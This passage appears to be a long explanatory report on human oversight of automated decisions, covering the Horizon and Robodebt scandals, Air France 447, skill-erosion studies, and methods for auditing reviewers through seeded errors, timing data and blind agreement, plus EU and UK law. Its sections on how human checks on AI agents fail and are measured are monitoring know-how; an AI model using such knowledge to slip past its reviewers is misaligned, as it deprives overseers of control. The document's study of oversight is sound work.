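From 2000, branches of the British Post Office kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall. Faults in Horizon sometimes produced shortfalls that did not exist, but the Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of the people it blamed. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses. Claimants had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade).

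Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false figures, and subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had it. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew this or should have known it.

Subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon's figures had almost no chance of changing anything. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how a subpostmaster who disagreed with a figure had to ring a helpline, because Horizon had no function for disputing it, and how the Post Office then treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt. She couldn't start a new trading period without declaring her accounts complete. Some subpostmasters borrowed money to pay. Others falsified their accounts to hide a shortfall they could neither explain nor afford, which was a crime and also removed the visible sign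 that something was wrong.

The Post Office could have investigated, because it had a contractual right to see Fujitsu's record of every keystroke and its logs of known bugs. As far as the court knew, no defendant in these cases received the bug logs. In 2010 a senior manager defended Horizon in an internal report, partly on the ground that courts kept convicting subpostmasters. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that "any perception that POL doubts its own systems" would halt every prosecution.

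The convictions depended on Horizon, so they could not show that it was reliable. Yet the Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), a summary of the judgment, notes that each successful prosecution appeared to reinforce the system's reliability. The court quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. In the other three cases, Horizon's data had not been essential to the prosecution.

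Even a very reliable system would not have justified the Post Office's reasoning. Suppose 10,000 branches each file one statement a month. The software reports a false shortfall in one statement in 1,000, and thieves cause real shortfalls in five branches. The software is right about 99.9% of the statements, but ten of the 15 shortfalls are false, so two-thirds of the people under suspicion are innocent. Anyone judging a complaint needs to know how often the system is wrong in disputed cases, and its overall accuracy can be a very poor guide to that.

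The inquiry has left its detailed account of who made which decisions for later volumes. These were still delayed in mid-2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

### Averages in place of payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Previously, when someone's tax records and reported earnings differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the new scheme covered 866,857 potential overpayments from three earlier years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

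If people did not explain the difference online, the system took the income their employer had reported and spread it evenly over the period, sometimes a whole year. But the law based benefits on what people had actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her pay for the year is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the system calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She is billed $2,600 plus a 10% penalty, a total of $2,860, although she owes nothing.

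Several people saw the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) names an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, who worried that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A brief to ministers in February 2015 still mentioned that the law would have to change, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. Cabinet approved the proposal, which claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same and did not mention averaging, the point that most needed discussion.

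Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so about 60% of the planned reviews could end in debts that were probably inaccurate, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Managers concentrated on the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and left staff concerns out of their briefings to the minister. In January 2017 a staff member told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, retired that year, The Canberra Times reports.

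The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The commission applied the civil standard of proof and did not think there was enough admissible evidence for criminal charges. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone only after advice from the Solicitor-General in September 2019. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people.

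| Step | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Subpostmasters reported false shortfalls | Lawyers, staff and the pilots revealed the problem |
| Interpret | The Post Office assumed theft or carelessness | Managers treated a difference between records as a likely debt |
| Discuss | The helpline treated disputed sums as undisputed debts | The Cabinet proposal left out averaging |
| Approve | Courts convicted people without seeing the bug logs | Cabinet approved the scheme without the legal advice |
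| Learn | Convictions counted as evidence for Horizon | Savings counted as success |

In both cases, people noticed the problem, but deliberation failed because others did not take their objections seriously. The Post Office failed mainly at interpretation, because it allowed only one explanation for a shortfall. Robodebt failed mainly at discussion and approval, because the written objection did not reach the people deciding. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that frontline staff have better ways to give feedback and that senior staff spend time in frontline work.

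Automation was only part of the cause. Officials concealed information from people who could have stopped Robodebt, and a government can pursue unlawful debts without automation. But under the old process, an officer had to look at each case and could ask for the missing evidence. Automation removed that check and let the government process far more cases. Both systems also left the accused to disprove a figure, often without access to the records they needed. Neither system used modern AI, and Robodebt's central error came from a simple division.

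### Who gets blamed

Most staff who doubt a system have less at stake than a subpostmaster did, but they still have a reason to keep quiet. If a reviewer in the claims office wrongly overrides the system, the mistake is hers alone, whereas if she wrongly follows it, she can say that she used the approved tool and that her colleagues would have done the same.

Suppose a wrong override costs her $900 of her bonus and a wrong approval costs her $100. To protect her bonus, she should override only if

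Chance that the system is wrong > 900 / (900 + 100) = 90%

If wrongly overriding the system costs the insurer as much as wrongly approving its decision, the insurer wants the reviewer to override whenever she is more than 50% sure that the system is wrong. At 70%, then, the insurer would want her to override, but she does better for herself by approving. The insurer may never find out, because this approval looks the same as one she had no doubts about.

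Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found some evidence of this uneven blame in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked roughly 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted its advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they gave no similar advantage to doctors who rejected it. The participants judged written scenarios rather than real trials, and following standard care protects doctors even without AI.

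People do override systems when they have little to lose by it, and their overrides can make decisions worse, as those of the hiring managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study did, so encouraging every override would be a mistake. A firm needs to ensure that reviewers have about as much to lose from a reasonable override as from a reasonable approval, so that their decisions depend on the evidence.

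The organisation has its own reasons to resist complaints about the system. When the Post Office considered a review in 2010, it was warned that doubts about Horizon would also raise questions about past convictions. An insurer that admits it wrongly refused one claim may have to reopen hundreds of similar ones. The longer a system has been running, the more past decisions depend on it, and the more expensive it becomes to accept a justified complaint.

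People who go along with a system can eventually be blamed too. A government taskforce found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. According to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, the taskforce found that the department's former head had, among other things, created a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems. She was one of the four people the anti-corruption commission cleared of corrupt conduct. But these findings came years after the decisions, so an official deciding in 2015 whether to object would have had more reason to worry about their manager's immediate reaction.

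### Four minutes without the autopilot

People who successfully challenge a system may then have to do its work themselves, and sometimes they have to take over because the system stops working without warning. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed. Two co-pilots had to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet while the captain was on his rest break.

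The speed readings recovered within about a minute. By then, the pilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft had climbed and slowed. It soon stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected it as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

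The BEA's findings fit better with the pilots never having fully acquired a skill than with their having lost it to automation, although people often cite the accident as an example of such a loss. The co-pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable speed readings there. The investigators also described surprise, poor coordination and confusing signals in the cockpit. Crews on other flights they examined had lost speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. The accident can't be used to measure how much flying skill automation removes, though it does show how little time pilots can have to take over.

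### Skill lost and skill never gained

The clearest office example of lost skill is an accounting firm described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023). Software had handled the firm's fixed-asset accounting, which includes working out how much buildings and machines lose in value each year. When the firm stopped using it, staff found they could no longer do all of this work themselves. The researchers concluded that relying on the software had made staff complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own skills and checked its results less, which made them rely on it more. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the decline.

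This is evidence of lost skill, but it comes from one firm and largely from interviews. Nobody had tested the staff before the software arrived, so the study can't show how much skill they lost. Some may have joined later and never learned the work.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

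The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study shows only an association between exposure to AI and a lower detection rate. The patients were different, and the doctors were busier: they did 1,382 examinations in the later period, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. This suggests that something besides the absence of AI had changed, such as the patients or the workload. Doctors may have lost some of their skill within three months, but establishing that would take a trial that randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

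In a randomised trial by Anthropic, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers, most of them junior, worked on tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant, and they averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had worked without AI. The largest difference was on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

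This is evidence that people failed to learn a skill, rather than lost one, since nobody knew the library beforehand. Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that AI caused the result, though it measured learning after a single short session. How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65% or more, while those who handed over the coding scored below 40%. Participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

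Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills they need to oversee it. An experienced assessor who gets out of practice can often regain the skill with a few weeks' work, but a recruit who has only ever approved proposals has no skill to regain and may not know which skills she lacks.

### What an organisation forgets

An organisation can lose an ability even if none of its members gets worse at anything, because experienced people leave and nobody has learned what they knew. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, calls the early stage of this capability masking. AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that they need fewer people, and the firm hires fewer juniors. The output still looks normal while the supply of future experts shrinks. Rohde combines other people's research and reporting into a theory, and has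 no data showing how often firms lose capability this way.

A shortage of senior staff may not appear until years after an organisation stops hiring juniors. Suppose an insurer's claims office has 20 senior assessors. Each year two retire, and two juniors who have finished five years of training replace them. If the insurer stops hiring juniors, those already in training will keep the number of seniors at 20 for five years. In the sixth year it falls to 18. Even if the insurer starts hiring again at the end of year five, no new senior will be ready until the end of year ten, when only ten will be left. A manager who looks only at the number of senior staff will see no problem until year six, when it is too late to avoid most of the loss.

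Hiring juniors isn't enough if the system now handles the simple claims they used to learn on. If the insurer hires two a year but they only approve the system's proposals, they won't learn to assess claims themselves.

Experienced staff also remember why rules exist. Suppose an office requires someone to ring the plumber whenever an invoice mentions a failed joint, because one supplier's joints were once found to be faulty across a whole estate. Ten years later, nobody remembers the reason. The calls seem to add cost without changing many payments, so a manager deletes the rule. Recording the reason for a rule helps only if somebody reads it before changing the rule.

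Robodebt's planners made a similar mistake with the old limit of 20,000 reviews a year, which partly reflected where the debts were likely to be. They assumed that the hundreds of thousands of unreviewed discrepancies contained a lot of recoverable money. According to the Royal Commission, most of that money had probably come from the files already reviewed, because officers had picked the most promising ones.

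Rohde also cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced developers working on their own large software projects were 19% slower with AI tools, though they believed the tools had sped them up. The developers said the tools lacked unwritten information about the projects, such as which old features still had to work. Those tools are now well out of date, and newer agents can read much more of a project, but they still can't read reasons that nobody wrote down.

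Organisations also learn from differences in how people work. If one assessor always rings the plumber and another rarely does, the office can compare how their claims turn out. If one system handles every claim the same way, the office has nothing to compare. In a 1991 computer model, the organisational theorist James March found that organisations could end up with less accurate knowledge if newcomers adopted the organisation's beliefs too quickly, because it then had less to learn from them. The model did not use data from real firms. An insurer that uses AI agents can create variety by having them handle a random sample of claims differently, which is easier than persuading assessors to change their habits. But somebody has to plan this variety, which used to arise from assessors' own habits.

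### Skills that a firm can let go

Every useful technology makes some skills unnecessary, and maintaining all of those skills would waste money. Few accountants add long columns of figures by hand, and their clients are no worse off. The colonoscopy result would also matter less if doctors always had a reliable AI system, since patients care about what the doctor and the system find together.

This reply holds when people can easily tell that the system has failed, have time to restore the skill or buy help, and don't need the skill to judge the system's answers or to learn other work. A broken calculator usually meets all these conditions, because the user can see that it isn't working and pick up another. Horizon's errors, however, looked the same as its correct figures, and the crew of flight 447 had only minutes. The accounting firm had more time, so relearning the skill was a burden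 but not a disaster.

Changes outside an organisation can make an old skill valuable again. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made the skill unnecessary. It brought back some of the teaching in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. A small number of trained people may be enough to provide this kind of backup.

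A firm can compare the yearly cost of keeping a skill with the loss it would prevent. Suppose the insurer spends $60,000 a year to keep a few assessors in practice and expects to need them once every ten years. Keeping the skill is worthwhile if their work would save more than $600,000 on that occasion. Pricing cracked hobs by hand would save far less, because anyone can learn to use the price list in an afternoon. Interpreting stained floors might save enough, because the skill takes years to learn and the office also needs it to recognise when the system is wrong.

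## Testing whether people are still deciding

An insurer may still employ assessors who can interpret a stained floor, but the insurer may not know whether they do. Their names go on every approval, whether or not they opened the photographs. To find out, the insurer has to audit how the assessors decide. Testing the AI system won't show this, because the system can be as accurate as the supplier promised even if nobody checks its work.

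### The order of an audit

The auditor first lists the decisions. In the claims office, the obvious ones are whether to pay a claim and how much. Somebody also decided that a failed joint on an invoice counts as a burst pipe, that payments up to $5,000 need no approval, and which claims a reviewer sees. An auditor who watches only the approval screen will miss these choices, each of which affects many claims.

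Next, the auditor finds out who can change each decision. She asks that person to change a test case while she watches, and notes what is on the screen, who else has to agree and when anyone last changed such a decision. If approving a refusal takes one click but reversing it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, the reviewer has less power than the job title implies. The auditor may also find some decisions that nobody can change.

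She then draws a random sample from all the claims, including those that agents settled alone. Complaints and overrides would show her only the claims that somebody already doubted. A simple random sample also contains few difficult claims. If a tenth of claims have conflicting documents, 100 files will include about ten of them, so she might instead take 50 files from each group. Suppose she finds five errors among the conflicting claims and one among the others. The error rates are 10% and 2%, which gives an overall rate of

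(0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 2.8%

Pooling the 100 files would have given 6%, because difficult claims make up a much larger share of the sample than of the office's caseload. Even if a random sample of 100 files contains no errors, the error rate could still be about 3%.

Once the auditor has the sample, she measures how people reviewed it and then interviews them about particular claims. Before a reviewer reopens a file from that morning, she might ask what they checked and what would have changed their mind. The answers may be unreliable, because people forget routine cases and can invent good reasons afterwards. She can test for this by including a claim the reviewer never saw. If the reviewer explains that one just as fluently, their other explanations are poor evidence that they read the files. The auditor should also ask what happened to the last person who overrode the system, because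 a manager's irritation would not appear in the logs.

Finally, the office rehearses a failure. With payments on hold, the auditor makes the intake agent label slow leaks as burst pipes. She times how long somebody takes to notice, tell a person who can stop the payments and get them stopped. If that takes four hours and agents settle 30 claims an hour, 120 claims would have gone through in a real failure. Staff then settle a morning's claims by hand. A rehearsal can find faults like the unconnected $2 million limit at Knight Capital. It can also make the office look better prepared than it is, especially if managers know the date and put their best people on duty.

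### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether there was time to read the file | A file can be open without anyone reading it, and experts are quick with easy claims |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the result | It depends on the system's errors as well as the reviewers' effort |
| Overrides by difficulty | Whether reviewers concentrate on doubtful claims | Somebody has to grade the difficulty without seeing the system's answer |
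| Requests for more evidence | Whether reviewers look beyond what the system gives them | A complete file needs no request, and a pointless request is easy to make |
| Agreement between reviewers working blind | How consistent people are before the system influences them | People with the same training can make the same mistake |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | What share of known mistakes reviewers find | It covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant |

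Averages can hide cases that reviewers barely consider. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, describes a recruiting manager whose software rates applicants green, amber or red. She concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. If she spends ten minutes on each of 20 greens and five seconds on each of 80 reds, her average is just over two minutes per applicant. That might look adequate, but she has barely considered 80 of the 100 applicants. An auditor should calculate review times and override rates separately for each answer the system can propose.

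Changes over time can be more informative than a single figure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer when an agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less as they tire, and whether they still ask for information when the stakes rise. But reviewers also get faster as they learn the work, and they disagree less when the system improves.

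Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. That reuse can also make the measures unreliable, because a reviewer who knows that her manager counts minutes can leave each file open while she answers email.

For the blind comparison, two reviewers judge the same claims without seeing the system's answer or each other's. Their raw agreement needs correcting for chance. If each of them approves 90% of claims at random, they will both approve 81% and both refuse 1%, so they will agree on 82% without reading anything. Agreement of 85% would be hardly better. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

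(85% − 82%) / (100% − 82%) = 0.17

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance.

The same claims also show how much the system influences people. If reviewers disagree with the system on 12% of claims when they can't see its answer, but override it on only 1% when they can, they are deferring to it on most of the claims they would have decided differently. They may be right to defer if the system is better than they are. To find out, someone independent has to rework the claims on which they deferred.

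### Why few overrides prove little

A manager who sees that reviewers override 1% of proposals may conclude that the system is excellent. The override rate has two parts:

Override rate = (system's error rate × share of errors fixed) + (share of right answers × share of those spoiled)

Very different offices can therefore have the same rate. In each row below, the reviewers handle 1,000 claims and override ten.

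| Office | System's errors | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, reviewers who notice only the obvious | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poor system, reviewers who override at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

Reworking the ten overrides from each office would identify the third, where nine of the ten replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It wouldn't distinguish the first two offices, where every override was justified, because they differ in the 990 proposals that the reviewers accepted. The auditor can rework a random sample of those, but when errors are rare she needs a very large sample to find enough of them, so planting known errors is often less work.

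If reviewers catch real errors at about the same rate as planted ones, an organisation can estimate how many real errors the system made by dividing the number that reviewers fixed by the catch rate. Ten fixes would imply about ten errors if the catch rate were 100%, but about 100 errors, 90 of them missed, if it were 10%.

### Planting known errors

To seed errors, someone who does not review claims puts known mistakes into the ordinary queue. The best mistakes to use are ones the system has really made, such as closed claims in which a dispute later exposed a slow leak. Reviewers should know that the office does this, but not when or in which claims. The person who planted an error must also intercept the claim before the office pays or refuses it. Anthropic used the same method when it showed testers a dangerous command in place of a harmless one.

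Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors. That is 70%, but 20 is a small number and luck plays a large part. A common approximation for the 95% interval, the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well, adds two hits and two misses before calculating:

p = (14 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 0.667

Interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 24) = 0.667 ± 0.189

The true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. If reviewers catch 140 of 200 seeded errors, the same method gives a range of about 63% to 76%. Using ten times as many seeded errors makes the range about a third as wide.

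The difference matters when the office estimates how many errors go uncaught. If the system makes 200 errors in 10,000 claims, the smaller test gives an estimate of between 28 and 104 uncaught, which is too wide a range for deciding whether to change anything. The larger test gives between 48 and 74. Even a test with 200 seeded errors would only just detect a fall in the share caught from 70% to 60% between one year and the next.

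These intervals treat each catch as independent. If four reviewers handle all 200 seeded claims and one never opens photographs, many of the misses have the same cause and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. With 20 reviewers, each would see only ten claims. A reviewer who caught seven of her ten could have a true catch rate between about 39% and 89%, so the office shouldn't use the test to rank its staff.

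The auditor must also count the correct proposals that reviewers reject, because someone who rejects every proposal catches every seeded error. She should report each kind of error separately where she can. Two hundred seeded errors spread over 40 kinds give only five of each, so it is better to plant more of the kinds that would do the most harm.

A seeded test probably makes reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. If the system gets 0.5% of claims wrong and the auditor seeds errors in another 2%, reviewers see errors about five times as often as usual. People find targets more easily when they are common, as Wolfe and colleagues showed with images of luggage. Seeded errors may also be easier to recognise than new ones, because they are kinds of error the office already knows about.

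### False threats at the airport

For decades, airports have used seeded errors as a permanent part of screeners' work. In threat image projection, software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who notices it presses a button. The software then displays a message that the threat was false and removes the image, so that she can check the real bag. If she lets the bag through, the software shows her what she missed. The airport keeps the results and can use them to decide who needs more training.

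Most screeners will never see a real bomb, so without the projected ones they would have almost no practice at finding bombs and no feedback. Constant testing also reduces the problem of rarity. In a one-week audit, reviewers see more errors than usual and may become less careful when the week ends. An airport screener can't tell beforehand whether a threat is projected, so the extra targets should help her find real threats that look similar.

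The method tests only how well a screener reads the image. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him did not find the fake explosive taped to his back. A projected threat can't reveal a poor body search. Similarly, a seeded claim can't show whether an assessor would have rung the plumber about joints that no document mentions.

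The claims office could copy the airports on a small scale. Four seeded claims a week would add up to about 200 a year, and reviewing them would take around 17 hours at five minutes each.

### An average of 1.2 seconds

Timing data are easy to collect, and occasionally they are enough to show that no careful review took place. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Software checked whether the code for each test or procedure was approved for the patient's diagnosis code. If it wasn't, the claim went to a Cigna doctor to sign the refusal. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

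At that average, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours. At one minute each, they would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. No one can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, these doctors were refusing claims without reading the files.

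Cigna responded that the reporting was full of errors. It says the process is simple sorting that matches codes, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also says that it approves and pays 94% of these claims automatically, that the patient has already had the treatment, and that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. In a 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give a different one. It said that medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

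Cigna's defence has some merit, because the time taken does not show whether a refusal was right. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing two codes may be enough, and the real decision was to put the test on the list. ProPublica reports that in 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, and estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. An audit of Cigna should concentrate on decisions like that one, because the signatures may have had little effect on whether refusals were right.

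Appeals would not have shown whether the refusals were right either, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. In the private Medicare plans it also sold at the time, patients appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures ProPublica quotes from a congressional committee's chair. So about 16% of all those refusals were overturned on appeal. Nobody had tested the four-fifths that patients did not appeal, and the people who appealed may have had the strongest cases.

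Customers sued Cigna in 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed some of the claims and has not ruled on whether Cigna did what the customers allege. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (August 2026) proposes a timetable in which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action continue into 2027.

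### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under an amendment that came into force in July 2026, these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Home insurance claims are not among the listed uses, so the invented claims office would probably be outside Article 14.

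Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, though people usually still have the right to have a person intervene. European regulators have advised that a token human gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that whoever reviews the decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

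In the Schufa judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to scores that somebody else acts on. Schufa, a German agency that rates how likely people are to repay a loan, argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person at the bank handles the case. The court didn't specify how strong the reliance must be, but comparing loan officers' decisions with and without the score would be useful evidence.

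Regulators enforce Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) reports that Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without human involvement. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports Uber's statement that people now take part in such decisions, but an audit would have to establish how much they contribute.

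Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy, says the change turns a prohibition with exceptions into "a right of challenge with safeguards". So firms can automate more decisions than before, but must let people challenge them and obtain human intervention. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. A statutory code should follow in 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

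The recruiting manager only glanced at the red applicants, so the ICO treats their rejections as solely automated, even though she was trained to review every score and rejected each applicant herself. The same manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others made with the same software on the same day. An employer can't defend itself by pointing to her training or her average time per applicant.

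### Whether such rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, doubts that rules like these protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and rarely notice when a system is biased. He also concluded that the rules legitimise poor systems, because a government agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who chose the algorithm.

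If the claims office's system wrongly refuses 100 customers and reviewers catch ten of the mistakes, the other 90 refusals go out with an assessor's name on them. This makes them look more trustworthy and makes them harder to contest. Without the reviewers, the insurer might never have risked using such a system.

Green proposes making institutions responsible. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then examine and reject that case before the agency started using the algorithm.

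The best reply is that his evidence counts against trusting untested oversight, but not against requiring oversight that works. Requiring oversight legitimises a poor system only if a signature is enough to satisfy the rule. The ICO's guidance and the judge's reading of Cigna's health plans both treat a signature without real consideration as inadequate, so a firm whose reviewers merely sign would be in breach. Dropping the requirement would also leave a wrongly suspended driver with nobody obliged to hear their side. A review before launch can't foresee every later update, so somebody still has to notice when the system changes.

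This reply depends on someone measuring the oversight, and the law doesn't yet clearly require that. Article 14, Article 22 and the British Act don't set a minimum catch rate or require firms to plant errors. Uber's case was relatively simple because nobody had been involved in the decisions. A driver would find it much harder to prove that a person had approved his suspension without thinking, and he would need the firm's own records to do it. Until regulators routinely ask for those records, Green's criticism will apply to many firms that comply on paper. Seeded tests could even worsen the problem Green describes in his second complaint, if managers used them to punish reviewers for missing errors that the firm had given them two minutes to find.

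## Redesigning the process so that people can deliberate

Suppose a test with seeded errors shows that the claims office's reviewers catch only 20% of the system's mistakes when they have about two minutes a claim. Telling them to concentrate probably won't help, so the insurer has to change the work. The smallest change is to have reviewers look at different things. Bigger changes, in increasing order, are slowing the agents down, hiding their advice until reviewers have formed their own view, and rewriting the reviewers' jobs. The insurer could also conclude that having people approve claims one by one wastes their time, and stop asking them to.

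### Fewer and larger decisions

The intake manager told her agent to take the cause of a stain from the plumber's invoice. That instruction changed the label on 60 claims in every 1,000, and nobody reviewed it. Reviewing those 60 claims at two minutes each would take two hours. With the same staff time, three people could discuss the instruction for 40 minutes, and one of them might remember floors where a failed joint had leaked for months.

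People have time for such questions only if they don't have to do the routine checks themselves. Software can confirm that the policy was in force, that the sums add up and that nobody has already paid the invoice. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest setting limits within which an agent may act without asking, and letting it finish a unit of work before anyone reviews the result. A claims reviewer would then see the proposed cause, payment and letter together instead of approving each separately. Claude Code users seem to give decisions of this size more thought, since they reject plans far more often than single commands.

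Developers favour moving checks earlier. Newman and colleagues asked them which of 14 practices had helped most with code review. The most popular, which 27% put in their top two, was expecting authors to check their own changes before asking a colleague to. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent came second, with 26%. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether either practice improved reviews.

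Larger decisions also do more damage when people get them wrong. A reviewer who approves one bad payment costs the insurer $4,000, while a manager who approved the intake instruction would cost it $100,000 for every 1,000 claims. Moving people's attention to plans and limits therefore helps only if they use the extra time and somebody later tells them how the decision turned out.

### Slowing the action

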